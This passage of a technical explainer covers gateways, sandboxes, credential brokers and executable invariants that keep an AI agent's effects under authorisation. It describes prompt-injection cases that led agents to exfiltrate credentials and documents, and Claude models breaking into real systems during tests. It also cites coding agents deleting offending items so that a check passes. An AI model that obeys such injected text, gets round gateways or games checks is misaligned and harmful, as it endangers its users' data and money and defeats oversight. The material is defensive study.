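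Such a rule can't cover ordinary test or build scripts, because changing them is often the agent's job, so the developer has to read the change before running it. For the invoice agent, the equivalent might be a spreadsheet that the accounts department opens with macros switched on. The gateway should treat handing over that type of file as an effect in itself.

Commey found eight faults in ZTAC while building the tests, and seven of them came from a mismatch between a name and the thing it refers to. In one, a reviewer approved reading a harmless file through a link. The agent then pointed the link at a file of secrets and reused the approval. ZTAC now ties each approval to the actual file. Commey reports that extending the attack suite kept revealing new aliases, so there may well be more.

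ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with eight approval prompts, but only four of seven longer workflows. It failed at building a program that starts other programs, at setting up a Python environment and at one common way of saving changes to version control. The broker had the same scores without the agent's sandbox, so these failures came from the rules for files and for the programs the broker starts, not from confining the agent's process. A request took about 4 milliseconds. However, the tests used scripted requests on one small project, and a real agent would need new versions of its tools that send everything to the broker.

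### A single way out of the machine

A designer can also restrict the network so that the agent's machine can connect only to the gateway. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents on the server platform Kubernetes that puts a gateway in front of all the tool servers and separately restricts which outside addresses the agents can reach. Without the address restriction, an agent could call a tool server directly.

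Such a lock covers only effects that travel over the network. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) states this limit for SoundGate, a gate outside the agent framework that every effect is supposed to pass through. The kernel can force network traffic through SoundGate, but the file system, shared memory and messages between local programs need further restriction.

Khan built SoundGate because pausing an agent inside its framework often fails to stop its effects. An agent may request two actions at once, only one of which needs a person's approval. In all five frameworks that offer approval before an action, the pause suspended only that action and the other went ahead, so half of a plan could take effect before the person rejected it. This happened in 215 of 1,200 test runs with live models. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and did not trigger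 the fault. An outside gate can hold both actions, provided that neither can take effect by another route.

People can also be wrong about whether the network is locked. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four such cases, including the malicious package mentioned earlier, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. A misconfiguration had left an internet route open, and according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the company nor its testing partner knew about it. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

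Even a correctly configured exit can allow too much. Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, had a list of permitted network addresses that included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could cause the agent to upload documents to that service under an attacker's account. The filter let the upload through because its destination was on the list. Anthropic now recommends treating each permitted address as a capability grant, because it gives the agent every function available there. The repaired filter accepts only requests that carry the session's own token, which blocks uploads to the attacker's account.

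### Keys that the agent never holds

A script that reaches the bank still needs bank credentials to show whom it acts for. If the agent's machine holds none, the bank refuses the request.

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a broker that holds credentials and uses them for the agent. An agent that needs an outside service goes through these steps:

1. It opens a session. The broker identifies the calling process from information that the operating system supplies, so the process can't claim to be another.
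2. It requests a capability with a stated scope, for example one method, at one address, with a message in a fixed format.
3. If the policy allows this, the broker returns a handle that works only in that session and expires.
4. The agent sends the handle with the details of a call, a sequence number, a timestamp and a random value that it uses only once.
5. The broker checks all of these along with the policy and the scope. It then adds the real credential and makes the call.
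6. It removes any credentials from the response, returns the rest to the agent and records the call.

A stolen handle is useless outside its session, whereas anyone who obtains an ordinary API key can use it from anywhere. The broker doesn't forward whatever the agent sends, because that would let the agent choose where to use the key.

The broker itself runs commands over SSH, a common way to run commands on another machine. Many systems let a program use an SSH key through a local socket without seeing the key. Jin and colleagues reject this because an agent with access to the socket could still use the key for almost anything. Before running a command, their broker checks that the command matches an approved pattern and that the remote machine has the expected identity.

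The CapSeal tests used prompts designed to make an agent reveal its web API key. Two systems that gave the agent the key leaked it in every trial, and CapSeal never did. No system leaked an SSH key or used a credential outside its scope, so the tests for those failures couldn't show whether CapSeal's extra restrictions help. CapSeal's broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH command.

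CapSeal assumes that the operating system keeps the agent's process separate from the broker's and that the attacker doesn't control the whole machine. If agent code can read the broker's memory, keeping the keys there doesn't protect them from the agent.

Kodathala's gateway runs on a different machine from the agent, which removes some of that dependence. He proposes three ways to close the bypass that he had observed and ranks them from weakest to strongest:

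- **Check the configuration.** A program scans the agent runtime's settings and reports an error if the built-in shell, file or web tools overlap with those behind the gateway.
- **Lock the network exit.** The agent runs on an internal network whose only way out is the gateway, and it has no access to the host machine's files. A forgotten built-in tool may still run, but it can't affect much.
- **Keep credentials off the agent's host.** The agent refers to each secret by name, and the gateway fills in the real value after it has authorised the call.

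The ranking makes sense for payments. A configuration check can miss a tool it doesn't recognise, and a network rule can contain a mistake, but the bank rejects a caller without credentials whatever route the caller took. The order may be different for other effects. Deleting a local file or sending customer data to a stranger's server needs no credential from the company, so a credential broker can't prevent either.

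Kodathala's main results don't measure how well the three remedies close the bypass. The gateway blocked every attack in tests on 15 models, but the experiment passed each proposed tool call to the gateway's policy, so it tested only the policy's decisions.

An exercise at Anthropic provides some evidence for combining the network and credential measures. A researcher sent an employee plausible instructions to paste into Claude Code, which included a hidden request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. The request appeared to come from the user, so the model's own defences had nothing suspicious to detect. Anthropic concluded that only restricting outbound network traffic and keeping the credentials out of reach would have prevented this.

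### Effects inside the tool's own code

The gateway itself can open a route by calling an executor that does more than its name suggests. The last section described tools whose descriptions leave out some of their effects. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes finding those effects by analysing the tool's code before anyone runs it.

Their example is a tool that writes text to a file. Its description doesn't mention that the code also sends the length of the text to a server that collects usage statistics. A static analyser, a program that examines all the paths through the code without running it, finds both the file write and the network connection and puts them in a short list of effects called a synopsis. The program that runs the agent compares the synopsis with the user's policy before each call. If the user is working on confidential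 code and the policy forbids network access, the program refuses the call.

This is too strict for effects that depend on the arguments. The analysis shows that the tool writes to some path, but not whether that path is in the project folder. The tool's developer therefore wraps each operation that has an effect in a small sandbox, which checks the actual path or address when the operation runs. Each call includes the sandbox's policy, so the same tool can follow different rules for different users.

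Since the developer might forget a sandbox, the analyser makes another pass over the code to check that every effect is inside one and that no instruction can change the policy before it reaches the sandbox. TACIT divides the work between its compiler and library in much the same way.

Adam and colleagues replayed three recorded sessions, each in a harmless and a harmful version:

| Protection | Harmless versions allowed, of 3 | Harmful versions blocked, of 3 |
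|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| One sandbox with fixed rules | 2 | 1 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 | 3 |
| Analysis and small sandboxes | 3 | 3 |

Six cases illustrate the idea but are too few to measure how often it works. The experiment also assumed that every call already had a suitable policy.

The prototype analyses Rust, whose strict types make effects comparatively easy to find. Many tools use Python or JavaScript, where the analyser would have to reject more harmless code to be safe. The analyser also can't check what happens inside shell commands, databases or web services. If a tool runs on somebody else's server, the user needs proof from the hardware that the server is running the program the analyser examined. A company that operates its own gateway can avoid needing this proof by building the executor from the code it analysed.

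### How many routes are there?

To show that no route avoids the gateway, somebody has to list the routes. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, did this for an experimental operating system, Anima OS, whose gateway is in the kernel. Agents run there as WebAssembly modules. Son counted 59 paths by which programs can ask the system for something:

| Kind of path | Total | Mediated | Not mediated |
|---|---|---|---|
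| Functions offered to WebAssembly modules | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Registered tools | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| System calls from ordinary programs | 21 | 8 | 13 |
| All | 59 | 43 | 16 |

Five of the 16 unmediated paths only read information such as the list of tools, and another five don't touch any protected resource. The remaining six do reach resources, including through calls that fetch data, change stored values and send messages. Son has postponed adding checks to these six. An earlier version of the paper reported 100% mediation across 123 paths, but Son withdrew that claim.

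The proportion of paths that are checked, 43 of 59, is a poor measure of security. Splitting one checked function into ten would raise it, and a single unchecked path that can send money would matter more than all the rest. The inventory is more useful for the reason it gives for each unchecked path. Those reasons also need examining, since a path that "only reads information" is still dangerous if it can read a bank password.

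Son checked the 20 tools by sending a trial call for each through the gateway without executing it. For the other paths, the argument depends mainly on how the code is organised. WebAssembly modules, for example, can't reference the internal function that calls a tool, so they have to use the version that contains the check.

The list covers only direct calls from a program to the system. It leaves out faults in the kernel, information that leaks through timing, and errors in the compiler that isolates WebAssembly modules. An inventory of a company's invoice system would also have to include scheduled jobs, backup programs, and any browser on the machine that is already logged in to the bank. The inventory would go out of date whenever somebody installed something.

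### What each layer contributes

These measures remove different things from agent code:

| Layer | What agent code loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Object: a request-only proxy in a safe language | References to the executor inside the program | A shell or another process acts outside the program, or agent code breaks out of the interpreter |
| Process: a sandbox that the kernel enforces | Access to files, other programs and local sockets | Another program later runs a file that the agent wrote, or the kernel has a fault |
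| Network: one exit, through the gateway | Connections to every other address | Agent code changes local files or misuses a permitted address |
| Credential: keys held only by the gateway | The ability to act as the company at an outside service | Agent code causes an effect that needs no key, or uses a program that is already logged in |

For the bank, the network and credential layers back each other up. Let N mean that agent code can open a connection to the bank, and C that it can obtain valid credentials. A script can make a payment without the gateway only if

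N ∧ C

that is, only if both are true. A mistake in the firewall makes N true, but the script still has no credentials. A password left in a file makes C true, but the script still can't connect. Someone has to make both mistakes before money can leave by this route. A browser that is already logged in to the bank defeats both layers at once, because it supplies the connection and the credentials together. Only the process layer stops agent code from controlling that browser.

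Deleting the company's invoice archive from a local disk requires neither a network connection nor a key. If agent code runs in an ordinary process, the sandbox is the only one of the four layers that protects the archive. The designer should therefore find the easiest combination of failures that would allow each effect, instead of counting layers.

Layers also help less if one fault can disable several of them. Claude Cowork runs model-written commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. Anthropic counts six isolation mechanisms there, but only two are enforced from outside the virtual machine. If the agent took complete control inside it, those two would still work, but the other four might not. For the same reason, the invoice company should enforce its network rule on a different machine from the one that runs the agent.

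Isolation also causes practical problems. Anthropic at first ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. It later moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only command execution inside. Customers' security software also couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so customers had to examine exported logs afterwards.

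The object layer is needed even if the other three hold, because a sandbox operates on files and connections. It can't distinguish a payment to the paper merchant from a payment to a thief when both go to the bank's address. The request-only proxy gives the gateway the payee and the amount in a form it can check, and the outer layers force agent code to use the proxy.

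## How is "no effect skips the gateway" turned into tests that run?

Each of the four layers in the last section can fail through an ordinary mistake, such as a password left in a file or an extra address in a network rule. So somebody has to check that every payment goes through the gateway, and recheck whenever the system changes. This is practical with an executable invariant, which is a property that must always hold, written as a test or check that a machine can run.

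"No effect skips the gateway" is not yet executable. A machine needs to know which changes count as effects, where to look for them and what each one should match. Programmers have four main ways to write such a check:

- An example test runs one scenario that a programmer chose, such as a request to pay a thief, and checks the outcome.
- A property-based test has the machine generate hundreds of random scenarios and checks the same property after each one.
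- An exhaustive check replaces the system with a simplified model, small enough for a program to visit every state the model can reach. Stefan and Mitchell checked the revocable forwarder this way.
- A run-time assertion checks the property in the live system, and stops the system or raises an alarm if the property fails.

Only a run-time assertion checks the payments that actually happen, but it may not detect a bad one until after the money has gone. An exhaustive check covers every case in the model but doesn't test the real code.

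### Six tests for the invoice gateway

The tests below use a fake bank. A separate program compares the bank's stored balances and transactions before and after each step and records every difference in an effect ledger, which is kept independently of the gateway's own log. Because the program checks the bank's data rather than calls to the `transfer` method, the ledger also includes payments made through `pay_batch`.

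The gateway is the one from the earlier pseudocode, but it also logs each approval just before it pays and has an off switch.

```
function new_world(situation = bank_accepts):
    bank   = FakeBank(situation)
    ledger = watch_data_of(bank)
    log    = GatewayLog()
    payments, off_switch = make_gateway(bank, log)
    return { bank, ledger, log, payments, off_switch }
```

The first test looks for an executor within the agent's reach.

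```
test no_executor_in_reach:
    w = new_world()
    for obj in reachable(w.payments):
        assert not is_executor(obj)
```

The function `reachable` applies the earlier graph condition to the objects of a running program. It starts at the proxy and follows every field, parent object and captured variable that agent code could follow in the same language. In JavaScript it stops at the gateway's closure. In ordinary Python it follows `__closure__` to `bank`, so the test correctly fails. The test catches a proxy that keeps the executor in a readable field. It misses an executor that agent code can get only by calling something, such as a forgotten `get_connection()` method, because `reachable` only follows references.

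```
test every_change_approved(program):
    w = new_world()
    run_as_agent(program, w.payments)
    for change in w.ledger:
        assert w.log.take_approval(change.payee, change.amount,
                                   before = change.time)
```

`take_approval` looks for a matching approval and crosses it off, so one approval can't cover two payments. A property-based tester can generate `program` at random, mixing valid, malformed and repeated requests with attempts to use other routes. The test catches any payment that reached the bank without an approval, whatever route it took, but misses a payment that the gateway wrongly approved, because the thief's payment then has a matching approval.

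```
test refusal_changes_nothing:
    w = new_world()
    before = snapshot(w.bank)
    answer = w.payments.request({ payee: THIEF, amount: "1240" })
    assert answer == "refused"
    assert snapshot(w.bank) == before
```

This catches a hook that lets a tool run and then withholds the result. It misses effects that happen later or elsewhere, such as when a refused request still leaves a job in a queue that runs overnight. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) makes the same requirement one of five invariants, but its validator reads a signed record of events instead of the bank's data. After a refusal, no later event in that branch of the record may have an effect. An unrecorded write would pass, so Rhodes and Kang have to assume that the record is complete. They support this assumption by giving credentials only to the component that performs effects.

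```
test late_change_ignored:
    w = new_world()
    raw = { payee: MERCHANT, amount: "1240" }
    between_approval_and_payment(w,
        function: try_to_set(raw, "payee", THIEF))
    w.payments.request(raw)
    assert payees(w.ledger) == [MERCHANT]
```

If the gateway hands the agent's own object to the bank, the money goes to the thief and the test fails. The test detects only changes to the request. It would not catch the double payment if a colleague paid the same invoice between the gateway's analysis and the bank transfer.

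```
test revoked_proxy_is_dead:
    w = new_world()
    w.off_switch.revoke()
    w.payments.request({ payee: MERCHANT, amount: "1240" })
    assert w.ledger is empty
```

An off switch that only removes the tool from the model's list fails this test, because agent code may have kept its reference to the proxy. The test would miss the race that Stefan and Mitchell found, because it waits for the revocation to finish before sending the request.

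```
test answers_are_plain_data:
    for situation in [bank_accepts, bank_refuses, connection_drops]:
        w = new_world(situation)
        answer = call_and_catch(w.payments.request, GOOD_REQUEST)
        assert is_plain_data(answer)
```

If the call throws an error, `call_and_catch` returns the error object, so the test treats a leaked exception as an answer. The test catches live receipts and exceptions that lead back to the bank. It misses a string that grants access by itself, as in the Tahoe file system. This gateway should return only "paid", "refused" or "unknown", so a tester can catch such a string by checking that the answer is one of those three.

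### A record that the gateway does not write

These tests can't rely on the gateway's own log, even though that would be easier, because a payment that bypasses the gateway leaves no entry there.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a system that has this weakness even though it keeps a tamper-evident record of what agents do on a personal computer. When Zhang edited an old entry directly in the database, the entry no longer matched its stored fingerprint. When an agent submitted 20 actions, PunkGo recorded all 15 permitted ones and rejected the other five. However, the agent runs each command itself and then submits a description of the result, and PunkGo checks only that the description has the right format. If an agent runs a command and submits nothing, every entry in the log is still genuine and the log shows no gap.

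Auditors call these two properties integrity and completeness. Signatures and linked fingerprints protect the integrity of existing entries, but they can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) gives an invented case in which a firm states that a person approves every external e-mail. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed one message, and the mail gateway's log shows that the message was delivered. But the firm's policy requires a grant from a separate authorisation server, whose complete log has no grant for that message. The auditor can reject the firm's claim only because three different programs wrote the three records. In live operation, the invoice company already has the bank's statement, which its gateway doesn't write.

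An independent ledger also catches effects that happen twice. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) describes 60 trials in which a tester forcibly stopped the software that runs an agent's tool calls and then let it recover. All 60 returned success, so a test that checked only the returned results would have missed the duplicate effects that some trials produced.

### Checking in both directions

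`every_change_approved` loops over the changes in `w.ledger`, so it passes when the ledger is empty. This weakness is common. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports an experiment in which coding agents had to write edits that met the letter of a requirement while defeating its purpose. In three unrelated tasks, they deleted the offending item instead of repairing it, and a check on every item passes once the bad item is gone.

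The remedy is to check from the log to the ledger as well. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, defines such a two-way condition. Let D be the changes that one finds by comparing the world before and after a run. Let S be the log's records of actions that somebody approved and the system then marked as successfully executed. The run passes if

π(D) = π(S)

where π reduces each change or record to its operation and its target, and repeats count. Every change then has a record, and every record has a change. Approvals whose execution failed don't belong in S, because they should have changed nothing.

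Suppose the gateway pays the paper merchant in all three of these runs:

| Run | Payments in the ledger | Executed payments in the log | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Merchant | Merchant | None |
| Bypass | Merchant, thief | Merchant | Thief, in the ledger only |
| Forged record | Merchant | Merchant, courier | Courier, in the log only |

In the bypass, agent code finds a bank password and pays the thief directly. The gateway worked correctly and its log is accurate, but the ledger contains a payment that is missing from the log. In the forged run, somebody adds a line to the log saying that the company paid a courier €300. No money moves, so `every_change_approved` passes. The courier never gets paid, and nobody at the company investigates because the log shows a payment. The two-way condition fails in both runs, and the mismatch shows which payee to investigate.

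If agent code can write to the log, it can defeat the condition by paying the thief and adding a matching line, which makes D and S equal again. Metere's threat model excludes attackers who can alter the log's storage, so the designer has to keep agent code away from it. The designer can't take this for granted, since one of the attacks on Commey's broker truncated its log.

A mismatch can occur without an attack. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026), which uses the same condition, points out that an action may partly succeed although the log marks it as failed, leaving a change that looks like a bypass. The invoice gateway will produce such a case whenever the connection drops after the bank has moved the money. Somebody still needs to investigate these cases, but the tester shouldn't count them as evidence of a hole in the sandbox.

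Because π keeps only the operation and the target, the condition also misses a payment of €12,400 to a merchant when the gateway had approved only €1,240. The invoice company can fix this by comparing the amount and the invoice number too. Comparing more fields won't catch leaks, because an agent that reads a price list and passes it on changes nothing in the bank. The test world should also have no other users, because if an accountant pays a bill by hand during the test, the ledger shows an unexplained payment.

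Metere tried the condition on teams of two to eight agents that read and overwrote files. The tests covered 27 combinations of team size, number of files and number of rounds, with 200 random variations of each. Each variation ran once without a fault and once with each of four planted faults: a bypass, a forged record, an approved action that silently did nothing, and an action that hit the wrong target. In these 27,000 runs, the check raised no false alarms and missed no faults. The condition catches these four faults by definition, so the result is good evidence that Metere's program is correct but little evidence of how often real systems have such faults.

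The same check can run in a live system. In Metere's design, it runs between rounds for some kinds of agent skill, and the runtime aborts the session if the condition fails. Aborting wouldn't recover the payment already made to the thief, but it might prevent another.

### Agent libOS and the check that the score missed

*Agent libOS*, by a different Zhang (2026), tests a much larger system of the same name, which sits between agents and their resources. It is built for agents that write their own tools, start other agents and save copies of themselves. An agent may change what it can ask for, but this must not change what it has permission to affect.

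The safety suite has 33 tasks, and each one lists the effects that it allows and forbids. The agents follow scripts, so a model's caution can't improve the score. If the test program can't determine whether an effect happened, it discards the result instead of counting it as safe. Zhang ran the same scripts on simpler arrangements and on versions of Agent libOS with one check removed, a method that engineers call ablation:

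| Version | Unauthorised effects, of all effects performed | Tasks that passed on safety, of 33 | Tasks completed, of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tool wrapper | 20 of 29 | 13 | 30 |
| Wrapper that asks for confirmation | 20 of 64 | 13 | 31 |
| Limits on whole categories of tools | 20 of 29 | 13 | 24 |
| Agent libOS | 0 of 119 | 33 | 33 |
| Without approval at the resource | 0 of 118 | 33 | 32 |
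| Without separate namespaces | 2 of 121 | 31 | 33 |
| Without reduced rights for child agents | 1 of 120 | 32 | 33 |

Zhang built the three simpler arrangements for comparison and deliberately left parts out of them, so their scores don't describe any real product. The scores do show why the percentage of effects that are unauthorised is a bad measure. Adding confirmation to the wrapper reduced it from 69% to 31%, but the number of unauthorised effects stayed at 20.

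When Zhang removed the approval check at the resource, the safety scores didn't fall. The only visible difference was that the agents no longer completed one task. Perhaps other checks refused the same actions, or perhaps no script attempted anything that only this check would stop. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, so 0 of 119 is evidence about the system as a whole but not about each of its parts.

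Zhang also links 149 written invariants to a collection of 8,903 tests, but says this coverage map doesn't prove that anybody ran the tests. A separate record shows that they ran and passed.

Zhang tested crashes with an independent ledger like the one in the invoice tests. A stand-in for the outside service kept the ledger on disk while a test program killed Agent libOS at six different points in an operation. After each of the six restarts, the ledger showed that the service had received the request at most once, as the test required.

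### Eleven bypasses in the closure audit

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) searched directly for bypasses in *Who Holds the Pen?*. Their system, SpecHarness, turns an agent's written instructions into requirements and independently determines whether the agent has met them. To block a forbidden action, SpecHarness has to control every path to the same effect. The paper calls an action closed if each available path either goes through authorisation or is denied.

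Before claiming this for any action, they ran a closure audit of 1,628 attempts to get around the check:

| Kind of attempt | Cases | Bypasses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | 220 | 0 |
| Another path to the same effect | 176 | 2 |
| Tricks with file paths | 264 | 3 |
| Starting another process | 132 | 4 |
| Malformed proposal | 220 | 0 |
| Authorisation with the wrong scope | 220 | 0 |
| Expired authorisation | 220 | 0 |
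| Fallback path | 176 | 2 |

All 11 bypasses used indirect routes. A tester who had only called the protected tools directly, or sent bad requests to the check, would have found none. The invoice suite is also biased toward direct tests, since four of its six tests go through `payments.request`. `every_change_approved` needs more programs that start processes, use odd file names and look for a second connection.

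Li and colleagues removed the routes affected by the 11 bypasses from the no-bypass claim. If the effects of such a route stay in an isolated workspace, SpecHarness lets the agent act and checks the result afterwards. It provides no strict enforcement for routes that it can't isolate or observe. For one benchmark, only 110 of the 250 strict requirements had protection that acts in advance, and the other 140 relied on checks afterwards.

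This is an honest way to state the result, but it makes the claim much narrower. Checking afterwards works for a file in a workspace that the agent can repair, but it would be useless for a bank transfer. The remaining claim covers only routes on which this audit found no bypass. About 3% of the attempts to start another process succeeded, so a larger audit might well find a bypass on a route that passed. As with Son's inventory of paths in Anima OS, the result depends on a complete list of routes and excludes undeclared external channels.

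### Breaking the system on purpose

A test suite may always pass because the system has no faults or because the tests can't detect them. Running the suite on a system with a known fault shows whether the tests can detect one.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) makes "no effect skips the gateway" a rule. In Soni's agent runtime, Antahkarana, one component judges actions and issues a token for each action it allows. The parts that perform effects accept nothing without a token. Soni wrote a small model of this arrangement and a program that visits every state the model can reach.

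For example, a model of a single invoice has five states: nothing submitted, request pending, refused, approved, and approved and paid. The program starts from the first state, tries every possible move, and checks in each state that no payment has happened without an approval. If the model is changed so that the bank can pay while a request is still pending, a sixth state appears, in which the invoice is paid but not approved. The program reaches it in two moves, "submit" and "pay". Because it tries shorter sequences first, it always finds the shortest route to the fault.

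In all 291 states of Soni's model, no action happens without a valid token, no token works twice, and an agent does nothing after a supervisor has stopped it. Soni then made three broken models, each violating one of these properties. The program found the bypass in four steps, the reused token in five and the agent that kept acting in eight. The test suite requires the program to find these faults, so a change that stopped it from detecting them would fail a test.

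The model is separate from the running code, so the two can stop matching. Soni therefore replays records of the system's actions through the model, and the build fails if the model rejects one. The model accepted a million artificial but legal records and rejected one bypass that Soni had written by hand. The live system also checks a sample of events against the same properties. Soni also writes example tests for each feature before writing the feature, and tests some of the later properties on sampled inputs, so Antahkarana uses all four kinds of check. Soni acknowledges that the proof covers only the small model and that nobody outside the project has graded the results.

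Showing that a test suite catches one badly broken version isn't enough to validate it. Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, wrote 11 checks for software that rebuilds a chat from messages arriving late, twice or out of order. A correct version passed all 11 checks, and a version with every fault at once failed eight. Most suites have about that much evidence behind them. Then they removed only the code that discards duplicate messages, and every check still passed. A separate rule about message order happened to reject the duplicates too, so no test could reveal that the code was missing.

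Xu and Tao added a twelfth check, froze the suite and asked an outside reader to specify ten new versions of the program, each with one fault. The suite caught five. It missed three because no test supplied an input for which the fault made a difference. It missed the other two because the fault corrupted the program's internal data, but no check looked at anything the corruption affected. After Xu and Tao added five tests, the suite caught all ten. They don't count this as a second measurement, because they had written the new tests to catch those faults.

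`late_change_ignored` has a weakness of this kind. The gateway protects itself by copying the request and freezing the copy. Suppose a programmer breaks it by freezing the agent's own object instead. The test tries to assign the thief's account number to that object, the assignment fails because the object is frozen, and the merchant gets the money. The test passes on a gateway that is open to the `toString` trick. A better test passes in an object that doesn't need to change:

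```
    raw = object whose payee is MERCHANT when first read
          and THIEF every time after that
```

The correct gateway reads the field once and pays the merchant, but the broken one reads it again when it calls the bank, so it pays the thief. People would probably miss the difference between these two tests unless they ran them on a broken gateway.

Breaking one part at a time also shows how many tests depend on each check. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* reports 43 tests and five deliberately broken versions. Disabling the eligibility check made 15 tests fail, while discarding the memory of completed responses made only two fail. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) uses ablations in the same way on a gateway called HCP.

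A demonstration against an attack needs the same control. The test script for ScopeGate, which Mellafe Zuvic published with the audit of agent frameworks, passes only if the payout that ScopeGate refuses goes through when ScopeGate is absent. If the payout failed either way, the refusal would be no evidence that ScopeGate works. The script also requires legitimate calls to succeed, so a gateway that refuses everything can't pass.

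### What a passing suite leaves open

Agent libOS had no unauthorised effect among 119. If n independent random trials produce no failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 119 trials, this limit is about 2.5%, or one effect in 40, which would be far too high for payments. The limit also assumes that future effects resemble the tested ones, but scripted tasks are not a random sample of what agents do, and an attacker looks for cases the tests left out. Zhang therefore doesn't present the figure as an estimate of real-world risk.

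More tests reduce the first problem but not the second. "No effect skips the gateway" applies to every program an AI model could write, and a finite suite runs only some of them. An exhaustive check covers every case, but only for a model with a few hundred states. Similarly, *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports a program that checks a list of routes to each effect. It rejected all 24 lists that had one planted fault, including five with a real bypass added, but it cannot detect a route in the installed system that is missing from the list.

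A proof can cover every input. *Agenra* (2026) describes an authorisation system whose central functions run in the proof checker Lean. The functions with proved properties also handle live calls, so there is no separate model that could stop matching the code. But Agenra still relies on the correctness of the Python code that carries each call to Lean, the written declarations of what each tool does, and the tools themselves. It checks that an approval exists and that nobody uses it twice, but not whether the reviewer was right to give it.

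For those parts, the company must again rely on testing. Tests run on a programmer's laptop wouldn't reveal that the production machine has a bank password in its environment or an extra open address in its firewall, so the tests should also run inside the deployed sandbox, with a test account at the real bank, after every configuration change.

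## What happened when two gateways were tested with the same invariants?

The tests in the last section check one small gateway. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, revised in November 2026, Ting Liu reports similar tests on two larger ones. Both gateways control calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools. One, HCP (Handle Capability Protocol), can give callers handles in place of data and keeps all its records in one central program. The other, an independent gateway, relies on access lists, which record who may do what. Liu wanted to know whether the protection comes from HCP's central design or from the rules that both systems enforce.

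### Eight rules, built twice

There are eight rules, and each is an invariant that both systems must satisfy:

- I1: The wording of a tool's description never gives anyone permission.
- I2: A person's approval counts only if the caller also has a grant, which is a recorded permission, for that action.
- I3: The adapter, the trusted code that connects the system to a tool, determines which resource a call will touch. The caller's own claim about this doesn't count.
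- I4: Authority belongs to an identified caller. Another caller needs a separate grant.
- I5: A grant covers particular actions on a particular resource, and stops working when it expires or somebody revokes it.
- I6: When a caller moves stored data to a tool through the system's transfer function, the system checks who owns the data and whether the tool accepts data of that kind.
- I7: Every refusal leaves a record of that attempt. A record of an earlier call doesn't count.
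- I8: A request must follow the protocol, and an approval works once, for one exact request.

Under I2, for example, a payment to a thief fails even if an accountant clicks "approve", because the invoice agent has no grant to pay that account.

HCP keeps the grants, the stored data and the running tasks together in memory. To read stored data, a caller presents the data's handle, and HCP checks that the caller is the recorded owner. The access-list system splits the work between a gateway, which identifies the caller and checks approvals, and a separate service, which finds the real resource, looks for a matching grant and records refusals. The system also checks who owns a handle, but it has no central task scheduler or data store.

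Liu wrote the second system without using any of HCP's policy or runtime code, which makes the two less likely to share a bug. But both systems follow the same eight rules, so testing them can't reveal a rule missing from the list.

### Eighteen attacks and 25 ordinary jobs

A script replaces the agent and sends each harmful request exactly as written. In one attack, a tool's description contains an instruction to send a secret to an outsider. Others use someone else's handle or replay an old approval. The simulated tools record what callers wrote and where they sent it, and Liu scored the attacks by their effects rather than by a task's reported status.

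The 25 legitimate workflows test whether a system refuses requests it should allow. In one, a caller has a grant to read somebody else's note. A server that checks only ownership would wrongly refuse this request.

Both systems blocked all 18 attacks and completed all 25 workflows.

Liu also built weaker arrangements for comparison. The weakest connects the agent to its tools with no authorisation. Another adds common precautions, including warnings about suspicious tool descriptions, an ownership check and approval prompts that the simulated user always accepts (in a variant, the user declines them). In an earlier version of the study, all ten attacks succeeded against the weakest arrangement, six against the one with precautions and none against HCP.

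The precautions stopped the four attacks that depended on a caller's identity or on skipping a step in the protocol. They also flagged the poisoned tool descriptions, but flagging them did not block the attacks. HCP blocked those attacks without having to recognise the poisoned text, because the caller had no grant for the action.

Liu designed each attack to break one of the rules, so a system that enforces the rules correctly should stop every attack. The perfect scores are good evidence that both programs work as intended, but they don't measure how often real attacks would succeed.

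### Sixteen missing checks

To find out which checks did the work, Liu copied the source code, removed one check at a time and ran the tests again, 16 times in all. Without grant matching, six attacks succeeded. The earlier version of the study had fewer ablations, and its results show how unevenly the attacks were spread over the checks:

| Check removed | Attacks that then succeeded, of 10 |
|---|---|
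| Grant matching | 6 |
| Approval | 2 |
| Protocol start-up | 2 |
| Protocol version | 2 |
| Handle ownership | 1 |
| Whether the receiving tool accepts the data | 1 |
| Record of refusals | 0 |

Removing the record of refusals let no attack through, but it left all ten refusals without the evidence that I7 requires.

In the revised study, several of the 16 removals made no difference to the results of the 18 attacks, so those results alone could not show that the removed checks were useful. Liu then exposed the missing checks with narrower tests, called witnesses. In one witness, the caller names one resource but the adapter finds that the call will touch another. Separate witnesses cover grants with the wrong scope, action or resource, and grants that have expired or been revoked.

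The reason is simple logic. Suppose a system allows a call only if it passes all of n checks:

allow = c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₙ

Removing one check changes the decision only for a call that fails that check and passes all the others. Blatant attacks tend to fail several checks at once. If an unknown caller uses an expired grant to request a million euros for an unknown account, the invoice gateway will refuse even without its expiry check. Testing the expiry check requires a call that is otherwise valid, such as the right agent requesting the right amount for the right merchant one minute after the grant expires.

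A suite therefore needs at least n of these near misses, one for each check. Extra dramatic attacks raise the number blocked without covering anything new.

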